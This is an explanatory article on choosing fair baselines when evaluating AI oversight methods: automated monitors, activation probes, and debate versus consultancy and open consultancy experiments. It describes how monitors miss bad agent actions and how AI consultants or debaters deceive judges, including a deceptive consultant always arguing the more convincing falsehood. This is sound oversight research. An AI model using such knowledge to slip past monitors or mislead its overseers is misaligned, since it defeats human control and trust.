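# Comparing AI oversight methods with alternatives that could really be deployed

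## What an oversight method can be compared with

An oversight method is a procedure for checking an AI system's answers or actions, either during training or once the system is in use. One example is an editor reading every letter an AI system drafts before it is sent. Another is a monitor, an automated check that reads a system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Researchers have also proposed more elaborate methods, such as a debate in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a working definition of human oversight in which someone has the explicit task of watching the system and stepping in when there is reason to. They call this oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

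Less likely than under what, though? A study of an oversight method has to fill that in, and its verdict can depend on how.

Much of the research concerns scalable oversight, the usual name for methods that would keep working when the AI system is more capable than the people checking it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs. The same paper reports no documented case of a frontier lab (a company building the most capable models) using such a protocol in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, in which the researchers themselves choose the alternative to compare the method with.

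### Three decisions and four references

A comparison is useful when it helps someone make a decision, such as which signal to train a model on. Developers often train a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards higher scores, so if the scoring mistakenly rewards a behavior, the model can learn it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents scalable oversight as a way to supply accurate scores when a task is too complex for people to verify. The alternative is then another source of scores, such as ordinary human ratings.

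A company that runs an AI system instead has to decide which check to put on its live actions. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. They distinguish it from slower, systemic oversight, in which a designer watches many cases over days or weeks and eventually retrains the system. Delay and cost per case matter a great deal for a live check and less for an occasional audit.

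When the decision is whether to release a system at all, the alternative may be to delay the release or limit it to fewer people. Whoever decides needs to know how much danger remains with the oversight method in place, as well as whether the method works better than another.

For any of these decisions, a study can set an oversight method against four references:

- **No check.** The comparison shows whether the method does anything.
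- **Current practice**, the check that would really be in place if nobody adopted the new method, with its actual error rate. The comparison shows whether switching would be an improvement.
- **The best affordable rival.** The comparison shows whether the same money and time would buy more elsewhere.
- **An oracle**, an imagined or laboratory-only source of verdicts that are always correct. The comparison shows how much room for improvement is left.

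An oversight method can be compared with no check at all, current practice or an affordable rival method. Each can serve as a lower baseline, a simpler arrangement that the method must beat to be worth having. An oracle can serve only as an upper baseline, a best case for measuring how far the method falls short.

Medicine has long-established terms for choosing what to compare a treatment with. The US drug regulator's guidance, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2001), explains that a control group shows what would have happened to patients without the new drug, or with a different treatment already known to work. It also warns that two drugs can look equally good in a trial because neither had any effect. It calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one "assay sensitivity". A set of test cases for monitors can also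 lack assay sensitivity. If the bad actions in the set are so blatant that every monitor catches them, or so subtle that none does, a new monitor will appear to match current practice even if it is better or worse.

### Error rates, and one monitor with four verdicts

A check can miss bad cases or flag harmless ones, and each error has its own rate. Suppose there are B bad cases and H harmless ones, and the check flags c of the bad cases and f of the harmless ones.

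- The base rate is how common bad cases are, B / (B + H).
- Recall is the share of bad cases that the check catches, c / B.
- The miss rate is the share that it lets through, 1 − c / B.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, f / H.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right, c / (c + f).

Unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, precision depends on the base rate. If bad cases become rarer while a check's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, a larger proportion of its flags will be mistaken.

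In an invented example, an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, so the base rate is 1%. A monitor flags 80 of the bad actions and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall is 80%, its miss rate 20%, its false-alarm rate 1% and its precision 80 / 179, or about 45%. It costs 10 cents an action, or $1,000 in all. Human reviewers, the current practice, catch 30 of the bad actions and cost $5,000. A cheap filter catches 78 and costs $10. For simplicity, the reviewers and the filter also have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

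| Reference | Bad actions it catches | What the monitor adds | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 80 more | $1,000 more |
| Current practice (reviewers) | 30 | 50 more | $4,000 less |
| Best affordable rival (filter) | 78 | 2 more | $990 more |
| Oracle | 100 | 20 fewer | nobody sells one |

Each row compares the same monitor with a different alternative. The monitor does worse than the oracle and much better than the reviewers. It catches more bad actions than the filter, but each extra one caught costs $495, so it is barely worth the money, if at all. That price is a bargain if a typical bad action wipes a customer database and a waste if it sends a duplicate email, so percentages alone can't show whether the monitor is worth using.

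The best alternative that could be deployed may well be a combination of methods that nobody has tested. Recall figures of 80% for the monitor and 78% for the filter don't show whether the two catch the same actions. If their misses were independent, running both on everything would stop about 96 of the 100 bad actions (1 − 0.20 × 0.22), with nearly twice the false alarms. If the monitor already caught every bad action that the filter catches, running both would stop only 80.

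One filter that needs little computation is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that such probes performed about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models and used far less computation, provided that obtaining the internal states takes no extra computation. The paper favours a cascade, in which the probe checks everything and a larger monitor checks only what the probe flags. This saves money, but the monitor cannot catch a bad action that the probe missed.

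### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

Someone who looks only at the oracle row and rejects the monitor for its 20 misses is making a mistake that the economist Harold Demsetz described in "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint" (1969). In the paper's central passage, reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, Demsetz complains that economists judging markets present the choice as one between "an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement", and declare the existing arrangement inefficient if they find a gap between the two. He called this the nirvana approach and contrasted it with the comparative institution approach, in which economists compare the real alternatives to find which copes best with the problem.

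Demsetz was criticizing a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize. Arrow thought free enterprise invests too little in invention, and he concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would need to finance research. *The Nirvana Approach*, a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, covers Demsetz's reply and the three fallacies he named.

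People commit the "grass is always greener" fallacy when they see the market's defects and conclude that the government would do better, without examining how the government would do. Peirce, a commissioner of the US securities regulator, illustrates it in the 2019 speech *Alligators in Nirvana* with a story credited to the economist George Stigler. The judge of a singing contest hears the first of two sopranos, notices some flaws, and awards the prize to the second without hearing her.

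The fallacy of the free lunch is to assume that an alternative costs nothing. Arrow observed that real economies lack markets for certain contracts that would let inventors pass their risks to others, and he called the result non-optimal. Demsetz replied that the absence of those markets is not a defect if running them would cost more than the better spreading of risk is worth.

The "people could be different" fallacy treats human nature as a flaw in one arrangement. Arrow saw it as a failing of the market that people dislike risk and take less care when insured. Demsetz regarded both as facts that apply under any arrangement, including government, since officials dislike risk too. He pointed out that mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up costs too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.

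Each fallacy has a counterpart in AI oversight. A company commits the first if it rejects a monitor for missing a fifth of bad actions and then relies on human reviewers whose miss rate nobody has measured. It commits the second if it judges the monitor against experts verifying every action but has no budget for experts. It commits the third if it assumes that reviewers will read the thousandth routine log as carefully as the first. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that real overseers overlook inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene effectively, and sometimes introduce errors and biases of their own.

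An analyst can still use the oracle as a comparison. Demsetz explicitly allowed an ideal norm as a yardstick, so long as the analyst compares every practical alternative with it and then picks the one that falls least short. In the invented example, the monitor falls short of perfection by 20 actions, the filter by 22 and the reviewers by 70. The analyst needs all three figures to choose a method, because the monitor's shortfall alone doesn't show whether another method would do better.

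Cole, in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), accuses Demsetz of breaching this principle himself. In a 1967 article on property rights, Demsetz examined at length the cost of turning an unregulated commons into a regulated one, then preferred private property without estimating the cost of converting the commons to that. Inventors of oversight methods risk the same mistake when they count every expense of a rival method but leave out the engineering time spent on their own.

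The argument is also a weaker defence of existing arrangements than its admirers sometimes suppose. Demsetz only assumed, with the words "let me suppose", that the missing markets would cost more than they would bring. The Fraser Institute chapter goes on to call their absence a market success, but it doesn't provide the measurement needed to support that claim. Current practice should not be presumed a success either. Ronald Coase, whom Cole quotes, better described the choice as one between arrangements "which are all more or less failures".

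### Rivals chosen because they are weak

A comparison between real alternatives can still mislead, because whoever chooses the alternative usually wants the new method to win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a weak baseline can make a mediocre method look strong, and recommends tuning the baseline with at least as much care and computing power as the new method.

Drug trials are a well-known example. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, without knowing the sponsors or the drugs' names and doses, and rated which drug had come out ahead. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid for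 them.

Dosing is one possible explanation. By the mid-1990s, several studies had put the best range for risperidone at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, with more side effects and no added benefit at higher doses, yet some competitors' trials allowed 10 or 12. Trials against olanzapine often stopped at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. Under the FDA guidance, readers should check whether a rival drug seems less effective because its dose was too low, or harder to tolerate because its dose was too high. Still, the review describes most of the biases it found as subtle and stresses that nothing proves they produced the results.

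Showing that a result came from the choice of a weak alternative requires rerunning the comparison with a stronger one, as McGreivy and Hakim (2024) did in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They studied attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with machine learning than with standard numerical solvers. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) had used a weak one. When they reproduced ten of the results against stronger solvers, the standard solver won in seven. One reported speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold, and a method reported as 12 times faster turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simpler problems, so the seven-in-ten rate can't be generalized to the whole field, but the reruns show that several of the headline results came from the choice of solver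 used for comparison.

Their two rules for a fair comparison apply to oversight with little change. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run faster if it may be less accurate. Similarly, a monitor set to flag more harmless actions will usually catch more bad ones, so a fair test compares how many bad actions each method catches at the same false-alarm rate or the same cost. The second rule is to use an efficient rival, which for a monitor means a competent, properly tuned alternative rather than whichever one was easiest to install.

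Formal rules have not eliminated weak comparators in medical trials. The Declaration of Helsinki, the ethical code for medical research, calls for testing a new treatment against the best proven one. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* cites a finding that 16 of 97 US cancer drug approvals between 2013 and 2018 rested on trials with a suboptimal control. In *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, Glaus, Herrle and colleagues (2026) examined 321 approved uses of new drugs in the European Union from 2011 to 2024, using the comparator that Germany's Federal Joint Committee considers appropriate as their standard. Only 58% had a trial against that comparator for at least one group of patients. Another 27% had a trial against something else, and 15% had no control group at all. The share with an appropriate comparator fell from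 78% of approvals in 2011–2012 to 39% in 2023–2024. Another country's committee might name different comparators. But the count is lenient, because a drug needed an appropriate comparator for only one group of patients, and Glaus and colleagues did not check whether the trials used the comparator correctly, for example at the right dose.

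## Choosing the lower baseline in debate experiments

Researchers who test debate must also choose a comparator, and they have chosen different ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. In experiments since then, its measured effect on judges' accuracy has ranged from a loss of 25 percentage points to a gain of 28. Some of this range is because some debaters and judges were much more capable than others. Much of the rest depends on what the judges in the comparison group could see and whom they had to listen to.

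### How the three procedures run

Most of the early experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a story about an alien ship that carries off a group of people. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and a tempting wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The judge sees the right answer and one wrong answer, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

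A debate over such a question usually runs like this:

1. The experimenters assign each debater one of the two answers, so one debater has to defend a falsehood.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. In later rounds they read the transcript so far and reply to it.
4. The judge reads the whole transcript and picks an answer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single adviser, the consultant, replaces the two debaters. The experimenters assign the consultant an answer, which is correct half the time, and the consultant argues for it while the judge asks questions. The judge sees both answers but hears a case for only one, and doesn't know in advance whether it is correct. To keep the amount of argument equal, the experimenters let the consultant write twice as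 much per round as each debater.

In direct question-answering, the judge works alone. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran two versions of it for questions about a text. In the version that serves as a lower baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. In the other, which is closer to a best case, the judge also reads the text.

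Since 2023, experiments with QuALITY have mostly hidden the story from the judge. The debaters or the consultant, who have read it, may quote short passages, and the software marks each quotation that matches the story word for word. The judge can trust the marked quotations, but anything else in the transcript may be a lie. In Michael and colleagues' debates between humans, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story.

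### Judges who could open the story

The earliest of these experiments gave the judges much more information. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid experienced writers to argue for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and to pick one to three supporting snippets from the story. They then gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. The workers could open the story in every condition. In one they had only the story, in another they also saw the snippets for both answers, and in a third they saw the snippets and the arguments.

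On about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the snippets added, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The ranking was the same on the other questions. Had the researchers used only the story-alone condition as their baseline, they could have reported that debate adds nearly 4 points. The snippets condition shows that the gain came from the evidence and that the arguments, if anything, reduced accuracy. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them.

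These judges read one argument per side and no replies, which hardly counts as a debate, so Parrish and colleagues had writers add counter-arguments in the two-turn experiment. They kept the 16 best performers out of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. All of them saw the snippets this time, because the earlier experiment had shown that snippets help. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers changed the bonuses to make judges abstain unless fairly sure, the figures were 66.7% without arguments and 64.7% with them. Neither difference was statistically significant. A study with 16 judges could miss a small benefit, but measured accuracy was slightly lower with arguments under both bonus schemes.

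This is a demanding baseline. The judges could search the story, and someone had already selected the best quotations for each side, so the arguments could help only by offering better reasoning about evidence the judges already had.

### Judges who could not

When Michael and colleagues withheld the story from judges, debate began to outperform consultancy. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.04). The study had no separate group of unaided judges, but judges stated a probability before anyone argued. In 91% of the debates, that probability was between 45% and 55%, so an unaided group would have been guessing.

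Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. With humans, accuracy was 6 points higher in debate and 6 points lower in consultancy, so the consultants' skill at deception contributed as much to debate's lead as the debaters' skill at argument. Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so poor at deception that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

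The scoring rule in this experiment provides another lower baseline, which accounts of the study rarely mention. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round, so a judge who answered 50-50 at the start and stopped would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancies and −1.20 in GPT-4 debates. Under this rule, which penalizes extra rounds and confident mistakes, only human debate beat the baseline on average. The size of the penalty for each round is arbitrary, but real overseers also have limited time.

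Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story, used language models as debaters, and added the missing unaided group, which they called naive judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Compared with no help, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both kinds of judge. Compared with consultancy, it raised accuracy by 10 points for humans and 22 for models.

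The researchers also made the consultants in this study unusually persuasive. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments and a second model selected the one most likely to persuade the judge. They did the same for the debaters. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy therefore depends partly on how hard the experimenters pushed the consultant to persuade, which a reader can't tell from the figure alone. That push isn't necessarily unfair to consultancy, since training a model on human approval creates similar pressure to persuade.

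### Nine tasks and four judges

A single reading task with a hidden story is a narrow base for any conclusion, so Kenton and colleagues tested debate, consultancy and direct question-answering on nine sets of two-answer questions. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. All four judges were models: the small Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Against direct question-answering, its record depended on the type.

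On three sets of questions about a text hidden from the judge, three of the four judges did better with debate than with neither debate nor the text, but debate didn't help Gemma 7B. All four judges did best when they were allowed to read the text.

Debate had mixed results on five question sets where the judge saw the same information as the debaters, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Gemma 7B did better answering alone. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037). For Gemini Pro 1.0, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.1). Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which got a small benefit from debate or none, as the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters.

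The last set combined text with images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it. Consultancy performed worst, and the difference between debate and direct question-answering was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues themselves suspect that consultancy is a weak baseline, though they call beating it encouraging. They would have counted a clear win over the unaided judge as strong evidence for debate, but they found one only on the tasks with a hidden text.

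### Why the verdict moves

The trouble with consultancy can be put in a line of arithmetic. Let q be the chance that the consultant has the right answer, R the judge's accuracy after listening to a consultant who is right, and W the judge's accuracy after listening to one who is wrong. Then

accuracy in consultancy = qR + (1 − q)W.

R and W are things an experiment measures. But q is a number the experimenters pick, and they have picked 0.5.

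Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published enough detail to show how much this matters. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether claims about the disease were true, with GPT-4o as debaters or consultant. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Their breakdown of the consultancy sessions works out at an R of about 84% and a W of about 37%. With those values, consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time, and would beat it with anything better. The calculation is crude, because R and W would not stay put. Judges who knew that an adviser was usually right would lean on it more heavily, and its remaining errors would fall on harder questions. It does show that a 10-point win for debate can rest on the choice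 of q. (Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, does away with the coin toss.)

Michael and colleagues set q at one half to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters who can't tell true answers from false ones will teach the model to sound right. A consultant who lies on half the questions is a deliberately extreme version of such a model. The even split also stops judges from scoring well simply by agreeing with the consultant. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained in the ordinary way may be right more than half the time.

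Consultancy resembles current practice in form. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. But consultancy does not reproduce the actual error rate of current practice. If debate beats consultancy, that shows debate copes better with an adviser who is often dishonest. This is useful to know, but it does not show whether debate would improve on the advisers people have now.

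The unaided judge has a different handicap, having to answer questions about a story without seeing it. Almost any method that conveys some of the story will help, including debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, and infer that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

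Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge transcripts containing only the debaters' arguments, only their verified quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone, which did well above the combination because free prose gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. The 90-second experiment found the same thing with crowdworkers in place of models. For questions of this kind, a simpler alternative to debate is therefore to have a model extract the best quotations for each answer without adding any argument. Khan and colleagues nevertheless kept the arguments in their main experiments, reasoning that people find such transcripts more natural to read and that they are closer to how people use language models.

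Whether hiding the story makes the comparison unfair depends on what the story stands for. If it stands for a document that a checker could open, the realistic alternative is a judge who reads it, and that judge beat debate every time in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues. If it stands for knowledge that a future AI system has and no overseer could absorb, the unaided judge is a fair comparison. Khan and colleagues had this second case in mind. They add that stronger models may also reason better than their judges, which hiding a story does not test. The tasks with nothing hidden come closer to testing this, and debate has shown little benefit on them.

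Direct question-answering may have an unfair advantage on those tasks, at least with model judges. Developers tune and test models on answering questions but hardly ever on judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that some training in judging would improve debate's results, but they did not test this.

### The judge's own earlier answer as the baseline

Another option is to compare judges with themselves. Rahman and colleagues asked their judges for a verdict before any AI system had argued, and again afterwards. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancy sessions. Starting accuracy was similar and there were 448 sessions of each type, so this is fairly solid evidence that debate helps people more than a consultant who argues for a randomly chosen answer. Judges with sceptical views improved under both procedures, and the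 gap between the two was only 4.7 points, which could have been chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues extended the idea to 507 human judges and a range of models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it supported some exploratory research and then moved on. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three turns, with at most 100 words a turn and no privileged access to a source text. Judges picked a statement and gave their confidence before and after the debate.

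The researchers had good reason to prefer this baseline to a separate unaided group, because accuracy after a debate doesn't show which judges learned something and which already knew the answer. Carro and colleagues also had about half of the judges start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one, so that they could see debate mislead judges as well as correct them.

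Human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). With consultancy they went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no real change.

The two groups did not start level, and the debate group's initial accuracy of 41.3% was worse than guessing. Replacing those judges' answers with coin tosses would have raised it to 50% on average. Some of the seemingly large 16-point rise may therefore come from debate making judges doubt wrong answers without showing them the right ones. After the arguments, the two groups were 9 points apart. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 judges, and a 9-point gap between groups that small could easily be luck. So the evidence that debate improved on judges' earlier answers is stronger than the evidence that it left them more accurate than consultancy would have.

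The results for model judges were less uniform than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved with debate, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The three small open models all got worse, with Gemma 3 4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, and from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy. Comparing only Claude's final scores would put debate about 2 points ahead of consultancy. But Claude scored about 6 points lower with debate than it did alone, though that drop fell just short of significance.

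Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, which fits much of the earlier work. The larger models had probably been trained on the relevant facts and had little left to gain, whereas the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments could not have known what happened in the hidden story. One of Carro and colleagues' own variations partly supports this explanation. They instructed models to hold a general belief about each topic, right in half the cases and wrong in the other half, which lowered accuracy before the debate to around 50%. Debate then significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still had no measurable effect for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4, so room for improvement can't fully explain when debate helps.

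Another alternative to debate is to ask the model directly. GPT-5.2 answering by itself was right on about 85% of the pairs, while people who had read a debate were right on 58%, so anyone who only wanted correct answers to these questions would ask the model. The human result matters for cases in which nobody can trust the model's own answer, and the questions here only imitate such cases. Carro and colleagues concede that the questions are simple in structure and that no domain experts checked the statements.

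The table sets out the comparisons, with "earlier answer" meaning the judge's verdict before hearing any argument.

| Study | Lower baseline | What the judge could see | Verdict on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Story alone; story plus snippets | The story, for 90 seconds | Ahead of the story alone, no better than snippets |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Story plus snippets | The story, for five minutes | No significant effect (72.2% against 74.8%) |
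| Michael and colleagues | Consultancy | Arguments and short quotations | Better with human debaters (84% against 74%), no different with GPT-4 (78% against 80%) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Consultancy; unaided judge | Arguments and short quotations | Better than both (88% against 78% and 60%) |
| Kenton and colleagues, text hidden | Consultancy; unaided judge | Arguments and short quotations | Better than consultancy; better than the unaided judge except with the weakest model |
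| Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | Consultancy; unaided judge | Everything the debaters saw | Better than consultancy; mixed against the unaided judge |
| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | Consultancy; earlier answer | The claim and the arguments, with cited sources | Better than both (70.1% against 60.0% and 63.2%) |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Consultancy; earlier answer | Both statements and the arguments | Better than the earlier answer (57.6% against 41.3%); lead over consultancy (48.75%) uncertain |
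| Carro and colleagues, model judges without implanted beliefs | Earlier answer | Both statements and the arguments | Mixed, from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 25 |

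## Comparing debate with a stronger single adviser and with equal compute

Consultancy is easy to beat partly because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, which nobody would require of a real adviser. The obvious fix is to let the AI system choose which answer to argue for. In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed this version as the baseline for debate research, arguing that anyone who studies debate should check that it improves on this simpler method.

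### Letting the adviser choose its answer

Open consultancy looks reckless if the consultant may be trying to deceive the judge. Roger's defence of it rests on the training, which repeats four steps:

1. The consultant picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
3. The judge reads the justification and estimates the probability that the answer is right.
4. The consultant receives that probability as its reward.

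After enough training, the consultant should pick whichever answer it can make more convincing. On new questions, its pick becomes the final answer, and nobody needs to ask the judge.

Let c(true) be the judge's belief in the true answer after hearing the best case for it, and c(false) the judge's belief in the false answer after hearing the best case for that one. If the consultant knows both numbers, open consultancy gives the right answer whenever c(true) > c(false), even if the consultant would rather mislead. For example, if the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the consultant gets a higher reward by arguing for the true answer, so it always does. In ordinary consultancy, a judge who accepts anything above 50% would accept either answer and be right half the time. To do better, the judge would have to know to set the threshold between 0.6 and 0.7.

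One of Roger's toy models shows how open consultancy could even beat debate. The consultant or debaters quote from a large collection of texts, without knowing that the judge reads only Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the true answer convinces the judge completely, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50-50. If a tenth of the texts are in Spanish (an invented figure), the judge of a debate is right on that tenth and on half of the rest, or 55% in all. Averaged over training, a consultant gets a reward of 0.55 for arguing for the truth and no more than about 0.5 for arguing for a falsehood. It can't tell which texts the judge will understand, so it does best by always arguing for the truth, and open consultancy is right 100% of the time.

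Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with a consultant trained in this way, would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the QuALITY reading questions. Roger also pointed out that ordinary training on human ratings is already almost open consultancy, since the model chooses its own answer and raters tend to reward answers that convince them. Open consultancy is therefore closer to current practice than consultancy in which a coin toss decides which answer the consultant argues for.

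### Two objections from debate researchers

Julian Michael, who led the study that introduced consultancy, defended the coin toss in a comment on Roger's post. Michael argued that if one judge can score 90% by deferring to an accurate model, while the judge of a debate starts from an even split, the difference between their scores mostly reflects what they knew at the start. Starting both at 50-50 isolates what the judge learns from the procedure and makes a small effect easier to detect. Michael never intended the coin-toss version for practical use, and considers open debate the fair comparison for open consultancy. In open debate, the model also chooses its answer but then has to defend it against the next most likely one.

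Roger accepted much of this and separated two research questions. The first is how to make debate work, and ordinary consultancy can serve as a "debugging baseline" for that. The second is how to use an expert you don't trust, which requires comparing debate with the best alternative that would still work if the expert were dishonest. Beating ordinary consultancy helps answer the first question but doesn't settle the second.

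Akbir Khan, lead author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, disputed the premise that the truth is more convincing. How convincing an argument is depends on the procedure, so the case for the true answer can be more convincing than the case for the false one in a debate but less convincing in a consultancy. For example, a capable model can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is irrational and that it is rational. A judge who sees only one argument may accept it, whichever it is, while a judge who sees both has to compare them. The judge's beliefs in the two answers must add up to 1 in a debate, but both could be 0.9 in two separate consultancies. If the false case is more convincing, a deceptive consultant can choose it every time, which makes open consultancy less accurate than a coin toss.

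The human experiments give some support to Khan's worry. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors in human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which is harder to do when an opponent is present.

Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, because the interaction between arguments often matters. But he thought only experiments could show when and on which tasks. He also thought people should be able to identify questions on which the judge's impressions are uninformative, and avoid relying on the consultant for those questions. This would be hard for a judge who, by assumption, knows much less than the consultant.

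### When trusting the adviser wins

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy, but without the training that Roger's argument depends on. They selected existing consultancies in which the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, had been assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. These consultancies resemble advice from an honest adviser who is sometimes mistaken. For open debate, they reused their existing debates and treated the debater assigned the model's preferred answer as the one who had chosen.

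Their first published figures understated how much the consultant helped. Roger noticed that on questions with nothing hidden from the judge, weak judges would have done better by trusting the consultant. This prompted the team to look for bugs, and they found that their code had selected the consultant's answer using the weak judge's model instead of the consultant's. Fixing this raised weak judges' accuracy with open consultancy to roughly what Gemini Pro 1.5 achieved alone, which was higher than their accuracy with open debate.

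In the corrected results, Gemini chose the right answer on 88% of the questions about a hidden text, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the hidden-text questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy. But consultants convinced judges of wrong answers almost as easily as right ones. With open debate, judges were slightly less accurate when Gemini had chosen correctly and much better at noticing when it had not.

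A little algebra shows how good debate must be to overcome an accurate adviser. Let q again be the chance that the adviser is right. A judge who always agrees has an accuracy of q. Suppose that debate leads the judge to reject a share b of the wrong answers and a share a of the right ones. Accuracy is then q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b, which exceeds q only if

b / a > q / (1 − q).

When 88% of the answers are right (q = 88%), debate improves accuracy only if the judge rejects wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which they reject right ones. A judge who rejects half of the wrong answers gains nothing overall if they also reject 7% of the right ones. At q = 71%, the same judge could reject about 20% of the right ones before the gain disappears.

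Someone who only wants answers from a model this accurate should therefore trust it, unless debate is very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. There is more reason to use debate when producing rewards for training. For that purpose, Kenton and colleagues consider it most important that the judge notices when the stronger model is wrong, because a judge who always agrees will also reward the model's mistakes.

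### The weak baseline problem and the agent score difference

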